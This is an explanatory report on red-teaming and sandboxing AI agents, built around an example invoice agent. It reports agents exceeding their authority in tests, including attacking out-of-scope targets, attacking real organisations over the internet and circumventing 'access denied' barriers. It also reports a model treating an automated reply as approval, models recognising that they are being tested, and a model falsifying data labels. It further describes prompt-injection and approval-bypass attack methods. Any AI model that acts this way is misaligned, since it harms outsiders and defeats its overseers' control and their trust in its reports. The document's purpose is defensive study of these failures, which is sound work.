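When several agents work together, one may accept false claims from another. Microsoft found that a compromised agent could exaggerate its permissions to the agent coordinating the work, which did not always check them. If the company split the invoice agent into one that reads emails and one that prepares drafts, the red team should take over the first and use it to tell the second, falsely, that finance has approved a new account.

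Red teams also target the people who supervise an agent. Microsoft's red team exploited bypasses of human approval more consistently than any other failure, though it gives no counts for its findings, so this ranking rests on the team's judgement. Testers wore reviewers down with requests, split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review, or exploited systems in which the model decided when to ask for approval. Some attacks ran from an outside message to a serious result without anyone approving anything. Microsoft advises building an approval request from the tool call itself, not from the agent's description of it. To test this on the invoice agent, a tester would check whether the approver sees the actual account number or only a reassuring summary.

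Testers measure harm by what the agent did. In one of Dingeto and Leeney's scenarios, a user asks an agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the person responsible for that account. A false note in the record says that such summaries now go to an outside address, and the agent sends the email there. The evidence is the recipient's address in the tool call, since the agent's final message to the user could be polite and accurate about everything else. Dingeto and Leeney also check whether the agent completed the user's legitimate task, so that a defence cannot score well by making the agent refuse to work.

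### People, competitions, fixed suites and automated attackers

Human experts are best at finding attacks that depend on how the parts of a system interact. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the product write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A standard list of attacks would probably not include that sequence. Testing also needs experts to judge results in specialised fields, where Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models less reliable as judges. An accountant, for instance, may notice that a tidy credit note makes no commercial sense.

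But experts are slow and expensive, and they have blind spots. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, note that manual testing is hard to repeat often and can be inconsistent. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reviews the criticism that in-house teams know too much about the system, lack diversity and look for the harms developers have listed, though users might name others.

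Public competitions bring in people with different ideas and no loyalty to the developer. Participants in CAISI's contest broke all 13 models. However, crowds tend to follow incentives. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) studied six exercises and found that crowdworkers and event participants usually had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Some kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy, so harder attacks could go untested. A competition also needs a target that strangers can attack safely. The company could publish a simulated invoice agent with fictional suppliers, but contestants would know little about the company's real approval process.

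A fixed attack suite is a stored set of attacks that a program runs against each version of the agent. It is inexpensive to run and repeatable, so it is well suited to catching an old weakness that returns after a change of model. However, the attacks do not adapt to the agent's responses, and developers may protect the agent against the suite's particular wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

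Automated attackers use a language model to write attacks and revise them after seeing the result. Zhu and Yang's system, TrajRed, turns general strategies into text for a particular task. It runs the target agent, measures how far the agent gets along a known sequence of harmful tool calls, and uses that measurement to improve its next attacks. If the harm takes four calls, an attack that produces three of them is more promising than one that the agent ignores, even though both fail. In a simulated Slack workplace, TrajRed succeeded in 77.1% of cases, compared with 58.3% for the best competing automated method.

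Dingeto and Leeney used 96 cases to compare how much an automated attacker gains from repeated attempts and from adapting to feedback. Letting the attacker try again raised its success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single fixed attack. Letting it adapt added another 8.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 21, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that adaptation helped. The results do suggest that a team with a fixed suite and a small budget should at least allow several attempts.

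Automated attackers are limited because somebody must give them a goal. TrajRed needs the harmful goal and an example of the tool calls that would achieve it, so it is unlikely to reveal a type of harm that nobody had considered. Its results also depend on the target's competence. Zhu and Yang warn that a weak agent may seem safe because it cannot complete the attacker's task. The same attack might start to work if the company later upgraded the model.

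These differences suggest dividing the work between the methods. For the invoice agent, people who understand finance and security would decide which outcomes matter and devise the first attacks. An automated attacker would search for variations, and the successful ones would join a fixed suite of tests that runs after every change. A competition would make most sense for a product that many companies use, because the cost of building a safe public target is easier to justify.

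### What PyRIT and garak do

Software can do much of the repetitive work. PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, runs attacks using a series of components. A dataset supplies prompts, and converters can translate, encode or otherwise alter them. An orchestrator sends them to the target and chooses what to send next, sometimes using a second model as the attacker. A scorer judges each response, and a database stores the exchange. Testers can replace any component, for example to try the same attacks on a different model.

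garak, an open-source tool from NVIDIA, is closer to a vulnerability scanner. It sends a model a large library of known probes and uses detectors to flag responses that look like failures. That makes it useful for a quick first check or for comparing two versions of a model, but a clean result only covers the probes in the library. The tool review in OWASP AI Exchange's guide credits both garak and PyRIT with testing direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user, but not indirect injection, the main threat to the invoice agent. The review dates from 2024, so either tool may have changed since.

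A more recent assessment, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), found a limitation that matters more for agents: PyRIT scores a model's text but does not by itself observe tool calls or changes in the agent's state. It also tests one target at a time, so it cannot test attacks that pass between agents. The Alliance, an industry body, rates PyRIT's coverage of core tasks such as sending and scoring prompts at over 95%, but its ability to check what a whole agent does at only 40%.

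Suppose PyRIT sends the invoice agent a false bank notice and the agent replies that it has processed the invoice as usual. A scorer that reads only the reply could record a pass while a draft with the attacker's account number sits in the payment system. A test can also overstate the danger. Some of the Alliance's sample tests tell a model that it has been promoted to administrator and ask it to reveal privileged information. If the model complies, this shows that it can be deceived, but not that a real system would give it an administrator's powers.

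A team can address this by connecting PyRIT to the agent's harness and adding a scorer that inspects the payment drafts. This takes engineering work, and the Alliance stresses that PyRIT depends on an expert to choose goals, attacks and models. Finding a model to play the attacker can also be difficult, because many models refuse to write adversarial prompts.

### Is red teaming security theatre?

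In 2024 Feffer and colleagues argued that the term "red teaming" had become too vague to support the claims companies and governments were making for it. They reviewed six exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming was, who should do it, how powerful an attacker to assume or what to report. Only three of the six exercises had led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none had led a developer to withhold a model. Outsiders often could not tell whether the problems had been fixed. The researchers concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", a show of safety with little substance.

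Feffer and colleagues saw some value in red teaming but objected to what people inferred from it. In every exercise they studied, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. A year later, Majumdar and colleagues argued that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" without a process for tracking and fixing what testers find. They also objected that AI red teams concentrated on models and neglected the systems around them. Microsoft's more recent work on memory, tools and human approval partly addresses that objection.

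OWASP AI Exchange's current guidance addresses much of the complaint about vagueness. It requires testers to set minimum coverage before they start, specifying which parts of the system they will test (the model's reasoning, its tools, the supporting infrastructure and communication between agents), how thoroughly, and with how many attacks. They must report any category of threat they did not test as a finding. Feffer and colleagues had similarly urged testers to disclose significant risks they knew they had not examined. For each successful attack, the guide requires the steps to reproduce it and the observed success rate, not just a pass or fail.

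A report on the invoice agent that followed these rules might list 30 attacks through email text and 30 through attachments, each tried 20 times. It might record that one attachment attack produced a draft with the wrong account number in 3 of its 20 runs, and that the testers did not examine altered database records or attacks that last beyond one session. Unlike a bare statement that the agent has been red teamed, this report would show a manager that the attachment problem needs fixing and that two important risks remain unexamined.

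The rules cannot make a company test thoroughly or act on bad results. A team could comply by promising ten easy attacks, carrying them out and reporting the results honestly. Outside testers may set a higher standard, but Feffer and colleagues note that they often lack the power to delay a release, while internal teams may have reasons not to recommend a delay. The company should therefore decide before the test which findings would stop the invoice agent's release, and give someone the authority to stop it.

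## Behavioural sandboxes: watching an agent act without real consequences

A behavioural sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent works with real or simulated tools while testers watch what it does. It is meant to contain the agent's effects, so that a mistaken payment never reaches a bank, and to reveal behaviour that nobody could predict from the code. Red teams can run their attacks there, but a sandbox is also useful without an attacker, because an agent may make mistakes or take unauthorised shortcuts while processing routine invoices.

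A sandbox has to show testers how an agent behaves while preventing real consequences, and these two jobs conflict. An agent with no tools can do no harm, but testers would learn almost nothing by watching it. If they connected it to a real mailbox and payment system, they would learn a great deal, but its mistakes could harm real suppliers. Most of the work of designing a sandbox goes into giving the agent enough to act on while keeping the effects inside.

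### Similar environments with different purposes

Engineers use several other environments that resemble a behavioural sandbox.

| Environment | What runs in it | What its actions affect | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural sandbox | An agent, on test tasks | Simulated or disposable systems | Learning how the agent behaves, including under attack |
| Malware-analysis sandbox | A suspicious file | A disposable machine | Deciding whether the file is malicious |
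| Staging environment | A new version of a product | Copies of the company's systems, and sometimes real outside services | Checking that the release works |
| Production runtime sandbox | The deployed agent | Real systems, within set limits | Reducing the damage when something goes wrong |
| Shadow mode | An agent, on copies of live inputs | Nothing, because the harness blocks every effect | Learning how the agent would have handled real work |

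A malware analyst opens a file on an isolated machine and logs which files it changes and which internet addresses it contacts, mainly to decide whether it is malicious. Testers can't reach a single verdict on the invoice agent, because it may handle one false bank notice properly and act on the next, so they need many scenarios and repeated runs. Some malware also stays dormant if it detects signs of an analyst's machine, and agents now present a similar problem.

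Staging environments are usually built for well-meaning users. A staging copy of a mailbox might still be able to send real email, which is a much greater risk when an agent is reading hostile text than when an employee is checking a new button. A production sandbox has to let legitimate work through, so it cannot block every real effect as a test sandbox can.

Shadow mode comes closest to real use because the agent meets a greater variety of phrasing, bad scans and muddled orders than any team could invent. For two weeks, the company could copy each morning's emails to the agent while staff processed the originals as usual. The harness would record each draft the agent tried to create but not pass it to the payment system, and finance staff would compare those drafts with what they paid.

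But shadow mode has drawbacks. The harness must block every route by which the agent can affect the world, including web requests, which can carry data out. When it blocks a draft, it must also send the agent some response, and if that response is an invented confirmation, the rest of the run is partly a simulation. The inputs contain real prices and bank details, which may go to an outside model provider. They probably contain few attacks, so a fortnight without incidents is weak evidence of security. Shadow mode therefore works better after sandbox testing than in place of it.

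### How Inspect keeps the agent's actions apart

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developed Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluating them. AISI's tests may involve agents that run their own code or work with many different systems, and it found existing sandboxes too restrictive. Some could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to the internet or a file system. AISI built its own sandboxing tools instead and described them in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025.

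In Inspect, the model and the harness stay outside the sandbox, and only the agent's tool actions run inside. Everything that happens inside starts with a command from Inspect. For example, if the model requests a list of the files in a folder, Inspect sends the command into the sandbox and brings back the output. Testers can therefore keep the records of the run and the password for the model service where the agent's commands cannot reach them, and they can change the sandbox without rebuilding the agent.

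The separation is not complete, because output from the sandbox has to come back to Inspect. AISI warns that agents may one day use that route to attack Inspect's own code. A developer can also accidentally weaken the separation by writing a tool that runs in the same process as the harness. A team that adopts this design for the invoice agent should check where each tool runs.

AISI's guidance on choosing a sandbox describes isolation along three axes:

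- **Tooling:** which tools the model can use, and whether it can execute code.
- **Host:** how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping to the machine it runs on, or damaging it.
- **Network:** which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet.

A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another. The invoice agent has three narrow tools and cannot execute code, so it has few ways to attack its host, and network isolation matters more. If testers left its mail tool connected to a real mail server, a message could reach a supplier however secure the host machine was.

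The toolkit offers three ways to build the environment. Docker Compose runs a group of containers, which are isolated compartments that share the host's operating system, and AISI recommends it as an easy place to start. Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, suits more complex environments and can start or stop containers as demand changes. Proxmox, which runs virtual machines, is for high-risk evaluations. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so an agent that takes over the machine still faces another barrier before it reaches the host, but virtual machines require more memory and time than containers.

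Containers would be a reasonable choice for the invoice agent as it stands. If the company later let it write code to read awkward spreadsheets, the team should reconsider, because an agent that can write code has many more ways to probe its surroundings. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. AISI's toolkit leaves technical staff and the senior person responsible for the risk to decide the level of isolation case by case.

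### Building a sandbox for the invoice agent

The team should first make sure the model, standing instructions, harness and tool descriptions match the version the company plans to deploy. It then replaces the real systems behind the tools.

Next, the team creates **synthetic suppliers, purchase orders and a few months of emails**, using email domains that nobody owns and account numbers that no bank has issued. The data should be as untidy as the real thing, with part deliveries, credit notes, crooked scans and two suppliers with nearly the same name. Copying the real mailbox would be quicker but would put confidential information in a test environment where things are meant to go wrong.

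The **simulated payment service** has to accept the same requests as the real one, enforce the same rules, return the same errors and keep stored data, so that an agent can look up a draft it created earlier. Omitting the account-number rule will make the agent look more dangerous than it is, while rejecting duplicates that the real service accepts will hide a fault. The safest approach is to run the real payment tool's code against an empty database with no connection to the bank. Where that is impossible, the team can write a simulator in ordinary code, which is more consistent, or have a language model generate the replies, which handles unexpected requests better. Public benchmarks such as AgentDojo include simulated tools, but not this company's payment rules.

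**Planted secrets** reveal leaks. Testers might give a rival supplier's order an unusual price, such as £417.83, that appears nowhere else in the data. If that figure turns up in a payment reference, the agent has disclosed a confidential price, and the testers know which record it came from. Searching for the exact figure would miss a price the agent had rounded or encoded, so testers should also examine anything unexpected it sends.

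A planted secret can also test for unauthorised shortcuts. The team could leave in a database note a fake password for editing supplier records, then see whether the agent tries to use it when a payment fails. The agent would fail the test only if it tried to use the password, not if it merely read the note.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a harder version of this test on OpenAI's own models. It used the most difficult problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. A model solves each problem by breaking into an assigned target and retrieving a hidden string. OpenAI hid a second string in nearby infrastructure that the model had no authority to attack, and ran the models with production safeguards off and at the highest reasoning setting. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure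 in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test used only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges, so a score of zero is weak evidence of how a model would respond to other temptations.

Before each run, the team resets everything the agent can change, including the mailbox, drafts, files and memory, and sets the clock back. Otherwise, a draft left over from the first run could make the second run's invoice look like a duplicate and distort the result. Only the linked runs that test for memory poisoning should keep the agent's memory.

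Finally, the team writes **normal, faulty and hostile scenarios**. A normal scenario might contain 40 genuine invoices, including one from a supplier that really has changed banks. A faulty one might make the order database time out halfway through, and a hostile one might add the false bank notice. Every scenario needs a safe way to finish, even if that only means leaving an invoice for finance staff with an explanation. Otherwise, testers cannot tell whether the agent failed because it was reckless or because the task was impossible.

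OpenAI followed the same principle when it tested its models in simulated offices with email, web browsing and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, many of the resources looked alike and the permissions were complicated, but each task could be completed safely. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an unauthorised transaction rate of 38.0%, compared with 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra. After OpenAI added a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%, which are still too high for an agent that pays invoices.

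Faulty scenarios can be very simple. In one OpenAI test, the model receives a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its answer ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had turned off controls that might have stopped the workarounds. Even so, a finance department would have reason to worry about an invoice agent that tries to get around a refusal from the payment service.

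A sandbox can simulate a hostile scenario without connecting to the outside world. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task but no internet access, and stored a simulated message board in its browser. The messages, supposedly from other agents, encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the percentages can be used to compare the two models but not to estimate how often it occurs in ordinary work.

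### GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulations

In September 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, a behavioural test of what an agent does when it could complete its task by exceeding its authority. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people rely on, in this case open-source projects. Researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to complete a simulated cyber evaluation and watched whether it would attack targets outside that task. The test followed several incidents, including one in AISI's own testing, in which agents took unauthorised action against real targets during cyber security evaluations.

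A tool called Petri used other language models to simulate the tested model's whole environment, including the result of every command, so no action could reach a real system. In the scenarios, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the challenge had failed. AISI also turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity, to see what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it.

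In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set, never did (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI then took the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack and stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

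The system card that OpenAI had published earlier in the month contains a separate set of AISI results. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra showed this kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. None of these figures is a general rate of misbehaviour, since each describes a particular set of simulated scenarios. In both sets, clearer instructions greatly reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it, so an agent's standing instructions are worth writing carefully but should not be the only safeguard.

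The model often asked for permission before attacking, but the simulation only ever sent an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Constantin reports that the model sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting that no person had written it. The invoice agent could easily face the same problem, since many finance mailboxes send automatic replies. Its sandbox should include a scenario in which the agent asks finance to confirm new bank details and receives only "Thank you, we have received your message."

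GPT-6 Astra's results also show why a company should not assume that a good score on one task carries over to another. The model never touched OpenAI's decoys, but it attacked out-of-scope targets in AISI's simulations. It did so at a higher rate than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had done better than that model in OpenAI's tests of whether it obeyed restrictions.

### Why behaviour may differ after deployment

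A sandbox test shows what an agent did in one artificial environment. To predict from this what the agent will do in deployment, testers have to assume that the differences between the two environments do not matter much.

Simulated tools are one such difference. OpenAI tried to measure their realism by replaying 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. A language model simulated the replies from the agent's tools, with some help from code running in a reconstructed workspace. OpenAI then showed another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, pairs of records, one original and one simulated, and asked it to identify the original. It chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen about 50% of the time, so the simulation was good but still distinguishable from the original. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have overlooked flaws that another reader would notice. In AISI's simulations,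 GPT-6 Astra sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in the environment.

Sandbox tests may also miss rare failures. In OpenAI's replay, a monitor flagged only 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses, or 0.063%, as misbehaviour serious enough that a reasonable user would strongly object. At that rate, a team that ran 1,000 such tasks would have had a better than even chance of seeing none. Running more tests helps find rare failures under conditions the sandbox includes, but not failures that depend on conditions it lacks, such as a bank holiday that delays every supplier's emails or an order database halfway through an upgrade.

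Testers sometimes change the agent's protections as well. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, the two models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI notes that the results do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards active, as they are in public use. For the invoice agent, the team could run hostile scenarios once with the email filter off, to learn what the model does with a false bank notice, and again with every control on, to learn which attacks get through the whole system.

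### When a model recognises a test

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and act differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. OpenAI treats it as part of "metagaming", a term from tabletop games for using outside knowledge to choose a move. A metagaming model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it as well as about the task.

A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. It might behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it believes nothing is real. AISI does not know how far the second explanation accounts for GPT-6 Astra's attacks. If the model attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described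 parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised action. An agent that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a simulation is therefore still unsafe if it can mistake a real environment for a simulated one.

The newest models often recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, it did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo concluded that low rates like this were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only a few days.

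Evaluation awareness seems to be a growing problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as reported in Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, while performing similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores under these conditions mean OpenAI is losing ground, and that without a change of course people should assume future versions always know when they are being tested. The first claim is more persuasive, because a good score means less if the model was more likely to know it was being tested. The second goes beyond the evidence, since more frequent signs of awareness do not show that a model recognises every test.

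Testers can try to **remove the clues** that reveal a sandbox. The invoice agent's sandbox should not contain a supplier called Test Company Ltd, a mailbox with no history or a password labelled "fake". In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Even if a team removes every clue it knows about, a more capable model may find others.

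**Starting from real work** avoids many of the clues in invented tasks that tell an agent it is being tested. In OpenAI's replay of past Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, far less often than in Apollo's tests, though the comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and methods differed. The rate in the original records, which came from a mixture of models, was 0.76%, so the replay may still have contained signs that it was a test. OpenAI also kept each earlier conversation fixed and generated only the agent's final turn. Such a test can show whether the invoice agent would create a bad draft today, but not how an unusual decision on Monday might lead to a worse one on Thursday. Shadow mode can follow the agent for longer, but the agent may realise it is being tested when its actions are blocked.

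Researchers can also **read the model's reasoning** and exclude runs in which it mentions a test. When OpenAI compared only the replayed tasks where neither model mentioned one, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so visible awareness does not explain its better result. This check cannot detect awareness that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not remain legible in written reasoning, and it found GPT-6 Astra better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. Outsiders may also lack access to the reasoning. Even Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's, and a company that rents a model for its invoice agent is unlikely to get such access either.

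A company can at least **vary what the agent is told**. It could run the same invoices with instructions that describe the system as live, as a test, or as neither, and compare the drafts. A large difference would be a clear warning. Similar drafts would be weaker evidence, because the model may not treat the description as true.

Fixed rules such as the account-number check work the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Sandbox results therefore matter most for behaviour that no such rule covers, such as which invoices the agent leaves out or what it tells the person who approves its drafts. This is also the behaviour about which a model that recognises the test can most mislead testers.

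## Keeping the test environment secure

A behavioural sandbox protects outsiders only while its boundary holds, and testing strains that boundary more than ordinary use does. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it would do without them, and they deliberately give it hostile material. Some tasks are very hard, and a few turn out to be impossible, which can lead a persistent agent to try approaches nobody planned for. The environment may also hold passwords or connections to the organisation's other machines.

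If the company has turned off the invoice agent's email filter for a hostile scenario, accidentally leaving a mail tool connected to a real server is a more serious mistake. The agent then has fewer protections than in normal use, so the test could be more dangerous than the finished product.

### AISI's incident in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation of hacking ability in which some agents acted outside the test. Each agent had to break into a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests, and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting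 harm, though a few actions had limited effects outside the test.

AISI ran the agents on virtual machines isolated from its other systems, and none escaped or tried to. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions like those of a human attacker. It also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. On AISI's own isolation axes, this setup protected the host but left the network open. Willison was most surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing.

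Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would take such actions elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left online, which resetting the sandbox between runs would not remove.

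On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself and flag actions outside its scope.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to agents persisting with a difficult goal. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to wrongly believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents broke them even when they had all the information they needed. OpenAI (2026) reports that the instructions also did not explain how agents were allowed to use the internet, although they listed which networks were in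 scope and named several systems that were not. AISI had not been sure that models with alignment training needed to be told this.

AISI also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. This may be the most useful lesson for other testers, because AISI already knew that its agents broke rules. On 21 July, it had reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Two weeks earlier, it had described using advanced models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search is worthwhile but unlikely to flag a setting that staff chose on purpose.

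### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes in August:

- **Internet access.** AISI would add fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, as it already had in its other evaluations. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.
- **Monitoring.** New tools would watch each evaluation as it ran and flag or block actions outside its scope.
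- **Test design.** AISI would assume that a capable model might exceed its task, and limit in advance how far it could go. It would also check that agents could solve each task by the intended route.

On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work. It called this the first phase and said more work remained.

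Network controls limit what an agent can do if it breaks the rules, while checking that tasks are solvable gives it less reason to break them. AISI was right to make both changes, because some agents went beyond their task even when it was solvable.

### Deliberate access, misconfiguration and circumvention

AISI had allowed its agents to access the internet. In other cases that became known last summer, the testers had intended to keep the agents offline.

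Some of these agents got online through a misconfiguration. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems after a testing partner mistakenly left internet access open. A Meta model hacked another company after a similar error, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Fortune (2026) named Meta's testing partner as Irregular, and news coverage quoted by Willison also links that company to incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Four competing developers were therefore exposed through the same supplier, just as separate controls can fail together if they share a weakness.

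In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got past their isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), very hard tasks contributed here too. Of the 898 tasks in the benchmark, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

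Each of these failures needs a different remedy. If testers grant access deliberately, someone should have to justify that decision and limit the access. To catch a misconfiguration, testers can try to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox before each series of runs, since telling the model that it has no internet access does not block that access. Preventing circumvention takes stronger technical barriers, quick repair of known flaws and a second line of defence. A thorough configuration check could have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, but not the one at AISI, where the network was open by design.

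Past incidents can also be difficult to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations where it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. That search missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, but found no others as serious. A team that records which tests can reach the internet would have far fewer transcripts to search.

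### ASD's guidance on test environments

In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance on containing agents during tests. It is mainly for organisations that test agents' hacking ability or plan to use agents in cyber defence. It focuses on tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It does not cover production systems, but the May joint guidance does.

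ASD warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's incident supports this warning, since the agents had a list of what was in scope and some went beyond it. ASD's recommended measures address different ways a test can go wrong.

**Threat modelling** addresses overlooked risks. ASD asks organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. The invoice agent's red team has already modelled how outsiders could harm the company, but for the sandbox it should also consider how the agent could harm outsiders, perhaps through its mail tool or a link in an invoice. The team should repeat the exercise whenever it tests a more capable model.

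**Limited permissions** reduce the damage an agent can do if it goes beyond its task. The invoice agent does not need an account on the company's network during tests, even if borrowing an employee's account would make the sandbox quicker to set up.

**Short-lived credentials** limit how long passwords and access keys remain usable after they leak or after a test ends. If the key to the invoice agent's test database expires each evening, a copy left in a log stops working within a day. Expiry works only for credentials that the testers issue. It would not have disabled the accounts that agents left online in AISI's incident, so testers also need to stop agents from creating such accounts.

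**Monitoring** addresses slow detection. ASD (2026) had already called in July for continuous monitoring of agents' behaviour, decisions and tool use, and AISI's three-day delay shows why this is needed. What is monitored also matters. Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, and a new type that can block actions as they happen caught them reliably, though Anthropic already knew what to look for. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident because it treated the environment as simulated, based on that reasoning. Outgoing data, which alerted AISI, is harder to explain away.

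**Rehearsed shutdown** addresses tests that continue after something has gone wrong. ASD advises organisations to test their emergency procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. The agent should also be able to stop its own task. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

**Incident response planning** is meant to ensure that warnings are acted on and that affected outsiders are told. One team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand its significance. AISI, by contrast, notified GitHub, where some of the activity had taken place, and helped remove what the agents had left there. ASD also expects organisations to apply the lessons of each incident to later tests.

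These measures need not be expensive for the invoice agent. The team could use a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model service, a password that expires each evening and an alert on any other outgoing traffic. One named person should have the authority to stop the test and practise doing so before the team sends the agent the first hostile email.

### Realism against containment

AISI had a good reason to give its agents internet access. Real attackers can download tools and look things up, so a test without the internet may underestimate what they could do with the same model. A developer that relied on the result might release the model with safeguards that are too weak. But internet access also creates risks for people who never agreed to take part in the test.

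Testers can often avoid this choice by installing the necessary tools beforehand, allowing connections only to approved addresses, or simulating the outside world. Each option leaves out some of what a real attacker could use. Any service that connects the sandbox to the outside also becomes part of its boundary, so the team must secure it too.

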